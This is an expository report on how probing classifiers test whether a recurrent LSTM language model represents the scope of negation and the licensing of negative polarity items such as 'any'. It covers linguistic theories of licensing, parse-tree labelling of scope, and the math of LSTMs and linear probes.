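# Probing a recurrent language model's hidden states for the scope of negation and other licensing operators

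## Licensing operators, their scope, and how a recurrent language model reads a sentence

In linguistics, the scope of an operator such as "not" is the part of the sentence that the operator governs. English does not mark where a scope begins and ends, but words such as "any" and "ever" are clues to its limits, because in most plain statements they are acceptable only inside the scope of "not". A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) asked whether a neural network trained only to predict the next word represents where the scope of "not" ends. They examined the network's internal states with a small classifier called a probe.

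### Words that need a licensor

"He didn't buy any books" is acceptable English, but removing the negation makes it unacceptable, as in "He did buy any books". "Any" is a negative polarity item (NPI), an expression that is acceptable only under a suitable operator, called its licensor. There are many other NPIs. Penka lists "yet", "in weeks" and "lift a finger" in the handbook chapter *Negative and Positive Polarity Items*, and Jumelet and Hupkes cite a survey that found NPIs in at least 40 languages.

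The restriction is odd because the sentences it rules out would make sense. Barker (2017), in *Negative Polarity as Scope Marking*, points out that "Ann saw anyone" could mean that Ann saw someone, but English speakers reject it. To learn the restriction from text, a network therefore has to pick up a pattern that knowledge of the world would not supply.

"Some" behaves in roughly the opposite way. It is a positive polarity item (PPI), a word that resists interpretation under negation. Penka's example is "I didn't call somebody", which is grammatical but cannot mean that I called nobody; it means that there is a particular person I didn't call. Since "any" and "some" fit the same slot in a sentence, experimenters can swap one for the other and compare. The comparison is slightly less clear because, as Jumelet and Hupkes acknowledge, "some" without emphasis can serve as a plain indefinite,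 much like "a", which makes "Bill did not buy some books" acceptable. "Any" can also express free choice, as in "Press any key to start", where it needs no negative licensor, so its presence in a text does not prove that a licensor is nearby.

### Scope as a position in a tree

"Any cookies haven't been eaten" is unacceptable even though it contains both a negation and an NPI. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) conclude from examples like this that an NPI is acceptable only if the sentence contains a licensor and the NPI is within that licensor's scope.

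Word order alone does not give the scope. One might guess that the licensor simply has to come first, but "The man who did not call bought any books" has the words in that order and fails. The structure of the sentence makes the difference, and linguists draw it as a parse tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases:

```
        S
      /   \
    He     VP
          /  \
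       did    VP
             /  \
          not    VP
                /  \
             buy    NP
                   /  \
                any    books
```

S stands for sentence, VP for verb phrase and NP for noun phrase. Two nodes are sisters if they have the same parent. The usual structural approximation of scope is c-command, which *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) takes from the linguist Tanya Reinhart. A licensor c-commands its sister and everything inside its sister. In the tree above, the sister of "not" is the verb phrase "buy any books", so "not" c-commands "buy", "any" and "books", but not "He" or "did".

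In both bad sentences, the NPI is outside the scope of the negation. In "Any cookies haven't been eaten", the NPI is part of the subject, high on the left branch of the tree, so the negation inside the verb phrase does not c-command it. In "The man who did not call bought any books", the negation is inside the relative clause "who did not call". Its sister is "call", so its scope covers only that word and ends before "bought". A reader going from left to right has to notice where the scope ends, and English often doesn't mark that point with a comma or any other signal.

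"Scope" also has a wider sense. Negation can reverse the content of a whole clause, including its subject. Penka notes that a subject can in principle be interpreted under the negation of its own clause. "Anyone didn't come" is still ungrammatical, so "not" licenses NPIs in a narrower stretch than the one whose content it reverses. In this report, "scope" without qualification means the narrower stretch, the licensing scope.

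C-command is an approximation even for that. Penka quotes a counterexample from Marcia Linebarger: "A doctor who knew anything about acupuncture was not available". English speakers accept this sentence even though the NPI is embedded in the subject, where "not" does not c-command it. This is awkward for any system that reads from left to right, because the licensor comes after "anything". The extent of the scope also depends on the licensor. Warstadt and colleagues note that in a simple question such as "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?", the scope is the entire clause.

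### What the licensors have in common

Negation is the most obvious licensor, but Penka also lists "few", "rarely", "without", "doubt", comparatives, "if", and questions. The best-known attempt to find a property they share is William Ladusaw's. Building on work by Gilles Fauconnier, he hypothesized in 1979 that an NPI has to be in the scope of a downward-entailing operator. Gajewski (2011) takes this hypothesis as the starting point of his own analysis.

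A context is downward-entailing if replacing a general term in it with a more specific one never turns a true sentence false. "Every student left" entails "Every tall student left". In Barker's formal version, a context $C[\;]$ is downward-entailing if, for all $P$ and $Q$ with $P \subseteq Q$, $C[Q]$ entails $C[P]$. Tall students are a subset of students, so the position after "every", which semanticists call its restrictor, qualifies, and an NPI can appear there, as in "Every student with any sense left". The verb phrase, called the nuclear scope of "every", does not qualify, because "Every student left" does not entail "Every student left quickly", and "Every student ever left" is unacceptable. The theory therefore predicts which of the two positions will accept an NPI, even though "every" contains no visible negation, and Barker counts this among the theory's great victories.

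"Only" and "most" are problems for the theory. "Only Ann read a book" can be true while "Only Ann read a long book" is false, because Ann may have read only a short one. The inference fails, yet "Only Ann saw anything" is good English. Likewise, "Most students left" does not entail "Most tall students left", although people accept "Most students with any amount of money left". Like "every", "most" licenses only in its first slot; Gajewski lists "Most students ever said anything" as unacceptable.

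Kai von Fintel accounted for "only" by testing inferences just in situations where the sentences' presuppositions hold. "Only Ann read a long book" presupposes that Ann read a long book. If she did, the sentence follows from "Only Ann read a book". Semanticists call this relaxed relation Strawson entailment, and Barker, who defends a different theory, admits that "it just feels right". Strawson entailment does not account for "most". It also does not explain the "any" in "I bought the cheapest laptop with any reviews", since the cheapest laptop with positive reviews may be a different one.

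Anastasia Giannakidou proposed instead that NPIs need a context that is not veridical. A context is veridical if a sentence placed in it has to be true for the whole to be true. "Ann doubts that Bill ate some fish" leaves open whether Bill did, and "doubt" is a licensor, as the theory predicts. "Only" is again a counterexample because, as Jumelet and Hupkes point out, "Only Bob ate fish" entails that Bob ate fish. Nirit Kadmon and Fred Landman suggested that "any" widens the range of things under discussion and is acceptable where the widening makes the claim stronger. On this view, "I don't have any potatoes" rules out even borderline potatoes. Critics replied with "This sequence doesn't have any prime numbers in it", where "any" is acceptable even though there are no borderline primes to add.

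Barker's own condition concerns ambiguity. A plain indefinite such as "a book" can often be interpreted either outside or inside the scope of another operator, whereas an NPI is always interpreted inside it. He proposes that NPIs are acceptable only where the outside reading does not entail the inside one, which makes it useful for the speaker to mark the difference. This handles "most" and conditionals without special provisions, but it also allows NPIs in contexts where they are unacceptable, and Barker offers it as a necessary condition that must be combined with others. Emmanuel Chemla and colleagues, whose experiments Barker describes, found that speakers accept an NPI to the degree that they judge its context to be downward-entailing, even where, as with "most", logic does not support that judgment.

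No theory yet covers every licensor, but this was less of a problem for the first experiments on networks. Jumelet and Hupkes used only "not", "n't", "never" and "nobody", which license NPIs on all of these accounts. They chose those words because a program can find them reliably in a parsed corpus.

### From words to hidden states

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state from that word and what it carried over from the previous step. It cannot look back at the text, so a "not" five words earlier can affect the next prediction only through the numbers the network passes from step to step.

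In the simplest recurrent networks the whole hidden state is computed afresh at every word, and old information tends to wash out. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the memory cell, with gates that control what enters, stays and leaves. The documentation of PyTorch's *LSTM*, the software that the network discussed below runs on, gives the equations. With each pair of constant terms merged into one, they are:

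$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current word, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $c_t$ is the memory cell. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the constants $b$ are the weights that training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each unit of the layer has its own gates. The candidate $g_t$ is new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the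 cell's content appears in the hidden state.

These gates would be enough to mark a scope. If one unit writes a value near 1 into its cell at "n't", the value persists unchanged while the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, and it is erased when the forget gate drops to 0 at the end of the verb phrase. The forget gate has to stay very close to 1 to preserve the value over any distance. At 0.9, about 59 per cent of the value is left after five words, and at 0.5 only 3 per cent. The equations do not require a network to use this scheme, and it might equally spread the information over hundreds of units. The last equation also means that a unit with its output gate shut can keep information in its cell that does not appear in the hidden state $h_t$.

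In a network with several layers, the hidden state of each layer is the input to the next. The last layer's hidden state goes to the output layer, which gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary a score, $v_w \cdot h_t + b_w$, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The scores are linear in the hidden state, and so is the logarithm of the odds between any two words:

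$$
\log \frac{P(\text{any})}{P(\text{some})} = (v_{\text{any}} - v_{\text{some}}) \cdot h_t + (b_{\text{any}} - b_{\text{some}})
$$

If a network gives "any" a higher probability relative to "some" after "He did not buy" than after "He did buy", its two hidden states must differ along the direction $v_{\text{any}} - v_{\text{some}}$. Jumelet and Hupkes chose a linear probe because the output layer could also draw any distinction that a linear classifier can draw from the hidden state. This argument is strongest just before an NPI. Elsewhere in the scope, the network might encode the same information in a form that no linear classifier can recover, so in later work Jumelet and colleagues took hidden states only from the position directly before the NPI.

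Most large language models since then have been transformers, which access earlier words directly through a mechanism called attention. Probing is still used, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count probes among the most widely used tools for studying the internals of models. Recurrence has also come back, for instance in the Qwen3.5 models, where three recurrent layers precede each layer of full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent state of such hybrid models contains the item the model is about to look up.

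### The Gulordava network

Much of the work on scope in recurrent models concerns a single network. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained and released language models for Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. The English model is an LSTM with 650-dimensional word vectors, two layers of 650 units each, and an output layer for 50,000 words, with one symbol for all rarer words. Its data came from English Wikipedia and contained about 90 million words and punctuation marks, with eight-ninths used for training and the rest for validation. Gulordava and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so keeping track of a "not" after its sentence ended would not have improved the network's predictions.

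The model is small. Jumelet and colleagues trained new copies of the same design and report 71 million parameters and about 40 hours of training on one graphics card. By the equations above, the two LSTM layers contain fewer than seven million of those parameters. The rest are in the table of word vectors and the output layer.

Gulordava and colleagues tested whether such networks follow sentence structure by measuring number agreement. After "the girl the boys like", for example, the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are". Their English LSTMs chose the right form in 81.0 per cent of sentences from a corpus and 74.1 per cent of nonsense versions, in which random words replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words. An LSTM that could see only five words at a time scored 70.2 and 58.2 per cent, so the longer memory helped. The English result rests on just 41 original sentences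 with nine nonsense variants of each, and accuracy was lower in English than in the other three languages. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues later examined the same English network unit by unit in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019).

Agreement depends on syntax and on the number of a noun. NPIs require more, because a network needs both the structure of the sentence and some information about which words license them. Jumelet and Hupkes gave this as their reason for studying NPIs. "The dancer was not saying" and "The dancer was really saying" have the same structure, with "not" and "really" in the same place in the tree, but only the first can continue with "that the guy had profited yet".

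## How a parse tree supplies a scope label for every word

Testing whether a network represents where a scope ends requires labelling every word as before, inside or after the scope. Jumelet and Hupkes needed labels for tens of thousands of sentences, too many to mark by hand, so they used a program that derives the labels from parse trees. They both trained and tested the probe on these labels, so a systematic labelling mistake would not show up as a low score.

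### Six patterns in parsed text

Jumelet and Hupkes used a parsed version of the Google Books corpus, with 11,213,916 sentences. Of these, 301,836 contained "any" or one of six related words: "anybody", "anyone", "anymore", "anything", "anytime" and "anywhere". They counted "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody" as the licensor in 123,683 of those sentences. The other 59 per cent presumably depend on different licensors, such as questions and "if", or contain "any" in its free-choice sense.

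A licensor and an NPI can occur in the same sentence without the NPI being in the licensor's scope, so the program then compared each parse tree with six patterns. Each pattern consists of a licensor and a phrase immediately to its right, which the program took as the licensor's scope. It found an NPI in such a phrase in 112,299 sentences.

| Pattern | Structure | Example, with the scope in brackets | Sentences |
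|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verb, licensor, [verb phrase] | He didn't [have any trouble going along]. | 70,017 |
| 2 | modal verb, licensor, [verb phrase] | I could not [let anything happen to either of them]. | 27,698 |
| 3 | verb, licensor, [noun, prepositional or adjective phrase] | There wasn't [any doubt in his mind who was preeminent]. | 8,708 |
| 4 | noun phrase, licensor, [verb phrase] | Those words never [lead to anything good]. | 3,564 |
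| 5 | licensor, [clause] | The trick is not [to process any of the information I encounter]. | 1,347 |
| 6 | licensor, [noun, prepositional or adverb phrase] | There was not [a trace of water anywhere]. | 930 |

(The six counts add up to 35 fewer than the published total.)

The patterns adapt c-command to the trees that parsers produce. Those trees are usually flatter than the one drawn earlier for "He did not buy any books", so "did", "not" and "buy any books" all have the same parent. Under the strict definition, "not" then c-commands "did" as well as "buy any books". The patterns therefore take only the phrase to the right of "not", which leaves "did" out of its scope.

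Patterns 1 and 2 differ only in the kind of verb before the licensor, and together they supply 87 per cent of the data. The labels therefore mostly describe the scope of "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb. In 47.2 per cent of the sentences, the NPI is exactly two positions after the licensor, as in "n't have any". As printed, all six patterns require an adverb as the licensor, so it is unclear how the program matched "nobody".

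### Five labels

Once the program has found the scope, labelling is mechanical. Words before the licensor get label 1 and the licensor gets label 2. Words inside the scope get label 3, except for the NPI, which gets label 4. Everything after the scope gets label 5. Jumelet and Hupkes give this example, in which the parser has split "didn't" into two tokens and treats punctuation marks as tokens too:

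```
word    The  man  that  died  did  n't  have  any  relatives  ,  but  he  died  peacefully  .
label   1    1    1     1     1    2    3     4    3          5  5    5   5     5           5
```

The sentence matches pattern 1. The sister to the right of "n't" is the verb phrase "have any relatives", so the scope ends before the comma. Jumelet and Hupkes particularly wanted the probe to detect the change from label 3 to label 5 at that point. They were less interested in labels 1 and 5 themselves, because words of every kind can have those labels.

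In a sample of 3,000 labelled sentences, 35 per cent of the tokens came before the licensor, 34 per cent were inside the scope and 18 per cent came after it. On average, only 2.9 tokens followed the scope, usually including the final full stop. In all six examples in the table above, the scope runs up to the full stop. Such sentences are a poor test of whether a network can find the end of a scope, because the punctuation marks it. Sentences with another clause after the scope, like "but he died peacefully", are a better test.

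### The subject and the four zones

Label 1 can apply to words inside or outside the scope of negation. In the example, the subject, "The man that died", is outside the licensing scope but inside the wider negation scope. A clause before it, such as "I knew the family and", would be outside both and would also get label 1.

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, separated the two cases by dividing each sentence into four zones:

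- PRE: words before both scopes.
- PRE-IN: words to the left of the licensing scope but inside the negation scope, chiefly the subject.
- IN: words inside both scopes.
- POST: words after both scopes.

In their example "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", "I see" is PRE, the second "I" is PRE-IN, "know anyone here" is IN and "I must leave" is POST. They gave "don't" no zone because it contains the licensor.

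For the IN zone, they reused patterns 1, 2, 3 and 5 from Jumelet and Hupkes, with only "not" and "n't" as licensors. The negation scope needed a different method, so they used a dependency parse, which links each word directly to the word it depends on (its head) instead of grouping words into phrases. Their program finds the head of "not", which is the negated verb or, after "be", an adjective. It then collects everything that depends on that head, directly or through other words, except coordinated clauses and verbs, loosely attached material such as "she says", subordinating words such as "that", and interjections.

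In the sentence about the man without relatives, the head of "n't" is "have". Its dependents include "man", with "The" and "that died" attached, and "relatives", with "any" attached. The second "died" also depends on "have", but as a coordinated verb, so the program drops it along with "but he" and "peacefully". The remaining words form the negation scope, and only the subject lies outside the licensing scope.

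The patterns matched about a quarter of this group's candidate sentences, compared with 91 per cent of Jumelet and Hupkes's. The Corpus of Contemporary American English contained about 143,000 sentences with both "not" and an NPI, and about 34,400 of them matched. The two groups may have filtered their candidates differently, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the patterns cover most negated sentences with "any".

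### Scopes that people marked by hand

Morante (2010) found that, in biomedical texts, the scope of a negation word depends mostly on its part of speech and on the syntax of the clause. This supports reading scopes off a parse tree. A stricter test is to compare those scopes with ones that people have marked.

The best-known data for this comes from a 2012 competition in which programs had to find negation scopes in Sherlock Holmes stories. The corpus has 5,520 sentences, of which 1,227 contain a negation (Morante and Blanco, 2012, *SEM 2012 Shared Task*). *Annotation of negation cues and their scope* (Morante, Schrauwen and Daelemans, 2011) sets out the annotators' rules. The main test is a paraphrase with "it is not the case that". "We did not drive up to the door" becomes "It is not the case that we drove up to the door", so the subject is inside the scope. The word "not" is outside because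 it does not reverse its own meaning, and discourse markers such as "however" are also outside.

Because these rules are based on meaning, they produce a different scope from the one in which NPIs are acceptable. "Watson did not solve the case" and "The case was not solved by Watson" mean the same thing, so the annotators had to mark the same content in both. But an NPI is acceptable in "Watson did not solve any case" and not in "Any case was not solved by Watson." BioScope, an earlier corpus of biomedical texts, is closer to the licensing scope in leaving out the subject, although it includes the negation word in its own scope.

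Even with written rules, annotators do not always agree on scope. Morante and Daelemans, in *ConanDoyle-neg*, compared two annotators using the F1 score, which combines the share of each annotator's scopes that the other also marked. When the whole scope had to match exactly, agreement was 85.04 out of 100 on *The Hound of the Baskervilles* and 77.31 on *The Adventure of Wisteria Lodge*. Counting single words gave 91.53 and 88.04. Packard, Bender and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Negation Scope Resolution through Deep Parsing*, also noticed that the annotators sometimes included the later modifiers in phrases such as "this irreproachable Englishman ready to swear" and sometimes didn't.

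To label scopes, Jumelet and Hupkes assume that each scope is exactly one phrase in the tree. In *UiO1*, Read, Velldal and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption on the Holmes stories and found a matching phrase for only 52.42 per cent of the scopes. The figure rose to 72.83 per cent when they ignored punctuation at the edges of phrases, and to 86.13 per cent when they also trimmed coordinated clauses, names used to address someone, and sentence adverbs. One reason for the mismatches is that about a tenth of the scopes have gaps. In "I spent the day at my club and did not return", the scope includes "I" and "did return" but not the words between them.

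These percentages do not transfer directly to the licensing scope. A gap between a subject and its verb is irrelevant if the subject is outside the scope. But coordination is a problem for both kinds of scope, and Read and colleagues found that their parser often got it wrong. If a parser attaches "and he left" inside the negated verb phrase, Jumelet and Hupkes's program will keep assigning label 3 to words past the true end of the scope.

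### When the tree and the meaning disagree

Even a correct tree can give a doubtful label when the sentence is ambiguous. In an example from Kletz and colleagues, "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there" can mean that Bob's presence kept Kim away, or that Kim went for some other reason. The "because" clause is outside the negation in the first reading and inside it in the second. An NPI is possible in the clause only in the second reading, so "Kim did not go to the party because anyone insisted" implies that Kim went. A parser has to choose one attachment for the clause, whichever reading the writer intended. "Kim did not tell anyone because Bob was there" would qualify for the data of Jumelet and Hupkes, and the labels of its last four words would depend on the parser's choice. If the parser makes the clause depend on the negated verb, the dependency method of Kletz and colleagues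 puts it inside the negation scope in both readings.

The annotators of the Holmes stories had a rule for "unless". In "would not let it go unless he had reason to think", Morante and colleagues include the "unless" clause in the scope of "not", because the negation applies to both the main verb and the condition attached to it.

Quantifiers such as "everyone" cause a different difficulty. "Everyone didn't leave" can mean that everyone stayed or only that some people stayed. In the second reading, "not" applies to the subject even though it comes later in the sentence, which linguists call inverse scope. Packard and colleagues use this sentence to show that the hand-marked scopes do not record how negation interacts with quantifiers. The labels from parse trees do not record it either, since "everyone" gets label 1 in both readings. An indefinite such as "a book" can also be inside the scope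 in the tree but outside it in meaning. As Barker points out, "any" cannot be interpreted outside the scope, so the NPI is good evidence that the scope extends at least as far as that word. In this respect, the data of Jumelet and Hupkes are safer than ordinary negated sentences.

Marcia Linebarger argues in *Negative Polarity and Grammatical Representation* that the condition on NPIs depends on quantifier scope, which is part of a sentence's logical form. The patterns contain no information about quantifier scope. Many speakers find "She didn't give every student any advice" odd, although "any advice" is in the verb phrase to the right of "n't". Label 3 therefore does not guarantee that an NPI would be acceptable there.

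Inverse scope also explains some NPIs that come before their licensor. Kletz and colleagues give the example "Examples with any relevance to that issue didn't come up in the discussion", in which "any" is embedded in the subject. De Swart (1998), in *Licensing of Negative Polarity Items under Inverse Scope*, holds that an NPI can precede its licensor only if the negation can be understood as applying to it, and that this reading is available only if the sentence also conveys something positive. This example does, since it suggests that less relevant examples came up. According to de Swart, "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is unacceptable because a subject consisting of "any" and a plain noun cannot convey something positive in this way.

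A program that follows the six patterns would label the words of such a subject 1, although an NPI is acceptable there. This is rare. In sentences that matched their patterns, Kletz and colleagues counted 35,938 with an "any" word in the IN zone and 711 with one in the PRE-IN zone. They inspected 250 of the 711, and fewer than 3 per cent were genuine examples of an embedded NPI.

Verbs like "think" allow a negation to be understood lower in the sentence than it appears, which linguists call negative raising. In an example from Jumelet and Hupkes, "I don't think I'm going to come to you for reassurance anymore" means roughly "I think I'm not going to come". Negative raising also occurs with "believe", "expect" and "want", but not with "say", since "Mary didn't say it would snow" does not mean that Mary said it would not snow. The labels do not reflect this difference. In the example, everything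 from "think" to "anymore" is labelled as in the scope of "n't", and "anymore" is marked as the NPI.

This is defensible for the licensing scope. "I don't think anyone is coming" is acceptable, with the NPI as the subject of the lower clause, whereas "I think anyone isn't coming" is not. Whether an NPI is acceptable depends on the position of "not" in the sentence as spoken, so label 3 is right for the second "I" in "I don't think I'm going to come". The label does not imply that the negation reverses the meaning of every word that has it, and a probe that gives the correct labels here does not show that the network represents what the speaker is denying.

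Free-choice "any" can be mistaken for an NPI. Kletz and colleagues give the example "there aren't any rules of logic so you can do anything", where "any" is an NPI licensed by "n't" but "anything" has its free-choice sense after "can". A simple word search would pair "n't" with either one. A correct tree keeps "anything" outside the scope of "n't", but free-choice items also occur inside negated verb phrases, where they match the same patterns as NPIs.

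To see how often such problems affect the data, Kletz and colleagues inspected another 250 sentences, this time with an "any" word in the IN zone. In 92 per cent, the word was an NPI and the "not" the program picked out was its licensor. The remaining cases involved a parser error, a different licensor or a free-choice item. If the 250 sentences were a random sample, the true figure is probably between 88 and 95 per cent.

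This is reassuring about the pairing of licensors with NPIs, but Kletz and colleagues used a different corpus and parser from Jumelet and Hupkes, who do not report an error rate for their own labels. The check also did not cover where the scope ends. A parser can pair "n't" with "any" correctly and still misplace the following clause, where the probe has to distinguish label 3 from label 5.

### A label from the whole sentence, a state from part of it

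Even with a perfect parser, a word's label could depend on later words that the network has not yet read. The program assigns labels after it has seen the complete tree, but the hidden state that the probe receives at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it.

In "I'm not taking any more risks than we have to", another sentence from Jumelet and Hupkes, the scope of "not" is "taking any more risks than we have to". It ends before the comma that follows "to" in the original. The sentence could already be complete after "risks", so the scope continues if the next word is "than" and ends if it is "but". The network has not seen that word when it processes "risks", but this doesn't affect the label for "risks", which is inside the scope in either case. "Than" is not much of a problem either, since the earlier "more" makes it likely.

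The trouble comes at the comma. Suppose the sentence has one of these two endings:

- I'm not taking any more risks than we have to, and I'm going home.
- I'm not taking any more risks than we have to, want to or need to.

In the sentence about going home, the comma comes after the scope and gets label 5. In the other sentence, it separates items in a list inside the verb phrase and gets label 3. The two sentences are identical up to and including the comma, so a network that starts both from the same initial state computes the same hidden state there. The probe therefore gives both commas the same label, and at least one is wrong. The word "and" can cause the same problem. It is inside the scope in "He didn't have any brothers and sisters" and after it in "He didn't have any brothers and he lived alone".

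This limits how accurate any probe can be. Let $x_1, \dots, x_t$ be the words up to position $t$, and let $y_t$ be the label that the finished tree gives to the word at that position. The best strategy is to choose the most probable label given those words, so with a fixed initial state no probe can exceed an average accuracy of

$$
A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(y_t = y \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\right].
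$$

If 80 per cent of commas after a certain sequence of words closed the scope, a probe of even an ideal network could be right about only 80 per cent of them. Jumelet and Hupkes do not estimate this limit for their data. The limit does not apply to models such as BERT, which Kletz and colleagues examined, because they use the words on both sides of each position.

The limit affects some of the five labels more than others. Every sentence in the data has a licensor, so label 1 is certain until one appears. The licensor is also usually easy to recognize when it arrives. Most of the uncertainty is between labels 3 and 5, near the end of the scope. An error there may mean that the network has lost track of the structure, or that it tracked the structure correctly but made a reasonable guess that the next few words contradicted. Giving the probe the state from one or two words later could distinguish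 these cases. If the network only lacked evidence, the probe should be able to label the earlier comma correctly from the later state.

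## The probing classifier and the 2018 experiment on negation

Jumelet and Hupkes had a label for every word and recorded the network's hidden state after each one. To test whether the states contain the information in the labels, they trained a probe to predict each word's label from the hidden state after it. Hupkes had earlier helped develop this method, called diagnostic classification, on a much simpler language than English.

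### Networks that do arithmetic

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, studied how neural networks process nested structure. They chose arithmetic because every expression has exactly one structure and one correct value. The words of their language are the integers from −10 to 10, the plus and minus signs, and two brackets. A typical sentence is (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). After the last word, a recurrent network must output the expression's value through a linear layer.

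Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained 20 gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks in a longer version of the work, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. A GRU resembles an LSTM but has two gates and no separate memory cell. Each network had only 15 hidden units and was trained on expressions containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the GRUs could also handle expressions with three, six, eight or nine numbers, and their errors grew slowly with length.

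Hupkes and colleagues described two strategies for getting the right answer. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the result so far and the pending operator, starts again from zero, and combines the two results when the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It has to store the operators outside the current brackets, because a plus inside a subtracted bracket means "subtract", but it doesn't store intermediate results. They call the cumulative strategy's current setting, add or subtract, the mode.

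Both strategies give −1 for the expression above, but they take different values along the way:

```
word               (   5   -   (   (   2   -   3   )   +   7   )   )
recursive result   0   5   5   0   0   2   2  -1  -1  -1   6  -1  -1
cumulative total   0   5   5   5   5   3   3   6   6   6  -1  -1  -1
cumulative mode    +   +   -   -   -   -   +   +   -   -   -   -   +
```

After the 3, the network's hidden state should encode −1 if it follows the recursive strategy, because 2 − 3 = −1, or 6 if it follows the cumulative strategy, because 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each of these rows from the hidden states of their best GRU. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive result. The probe for the mode was 98 to 100 per cent accurate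 on expressions with up to five numbers and 93 per cent on those with nine.

Comparing the two strategies is more informative than looking at either score alone. The same kind of probe, applied to the same states, scored well under one hypothesis and badly under the other, so the good score is unlikely to be due to the probe's power.

The cumulative strategy was still not a perfect match. The probes did very well on expressions that branch to the left, such as (((3 − 1) − 5) − 4), and poorly on those that branch to the right, such as (3 + (1 + (2 + 4))). The strategy predicts the opposite, since it relies on stored operators mainly in left-branching expressions. Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, suggested that the network stores an operator only when a minus comes before a bracket. The network would then need to register whether it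 is inside the scope of a minus sign.

Hupkes trained probes for this property, and they could predict it from the states of nearly all the networks, both LSTMs and GRUs. They could also predict how many brackets still had to close before the scope ended. In the best network of each type, one of the 15 units was enough to predict the property almost perfectly, even though the probe had given large weights to several. A probe's weights therefore don't reliably show where a network stores information.

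The scope of a minus sign is a close parallel to the scope of "not", except that in arithmetic a bracket marks the end.

### The probe as a formula

Several groups developed this method at about the same time. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) lists four names for it: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors.

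Belinkov describes a probing experiment as a combination of two models and two datasets. The original model $f$, here the Gulordava network, learns its own task from its own data. The probe $g$ learns a different task from a second dataset, labeled for the property of interest. The probe's accuracy depends on all four components, so it doesn't measure the original model alone.

In the scope experiment, the network reads a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and produces a hidden state $h_t$ of 650 numbers after each word. The parse tree supplies the label $y_t$, a number from 1 to 5. The probe is a logistic regression, which turns the state into a probability for each label:

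$$
p(y_t = k \mid h_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h_t + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} \exp(w_j \cdot h_t + b_j)}
$$

The matrix $W$ has one row $w_k$ of 650 weights for each label, and $b$ contains one constant for each label, which makes 3,255 adjustable numbers in total. Training chooses them to minimize the cross-entropy loss over $N$ pairs of a state and its label:

$$
L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i)
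$$

The loss is low when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the network frozen, because training the network too would teach it about scope, and the experimenters want to find out whether it had already learned about it. They then measure how often the probe's most probable label is correct on pairs they kept out of training.

To choose between labels 3 and 5, inside and after the scope, the probe only needs the sign of

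$$
(w_3 - w_5) \cdot h_t + (b_3 - b_5).
$$

The probe's log odds between two labels are a linear function of the hidden state, as are the network's own log odds between "any" and "some", so the probe divides the space of hidden states with flat boundaries.

The probe receives one hidden state at a time, without the word itself, its position or the neighbouring states. It can use only the hidden state at "relatives" to classify that word as inside the scope of negation in "n't have any relatives".

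### Why the probe is linear

The main argument for a linear probe is that the output layer is also linear, so it could draw the same distinctions. A more practical reason is that Veldhoen and colleagues wanted the probe to read out information, not perform complex computations. If a hidden state contained only the identities of the last few words, a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the syntax on its own, and its accuracy would wrongly suggest that the network had done so.

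Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite choice. As Belinkov summarizes their position, the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure that information, but Jumelet and Hupkes wanted to know what the output layer could use, and a linear probe is better for that.

But the hidden state goes into the gates at the next word as well as the output layer. Hupkes and colleagues warned that probing the gates themselves might require a non-linear classifier, because their contents pass through a multiplication and a non-linear function before the network uses them. Much the same applies to information in the hidden state that only matters at later words.

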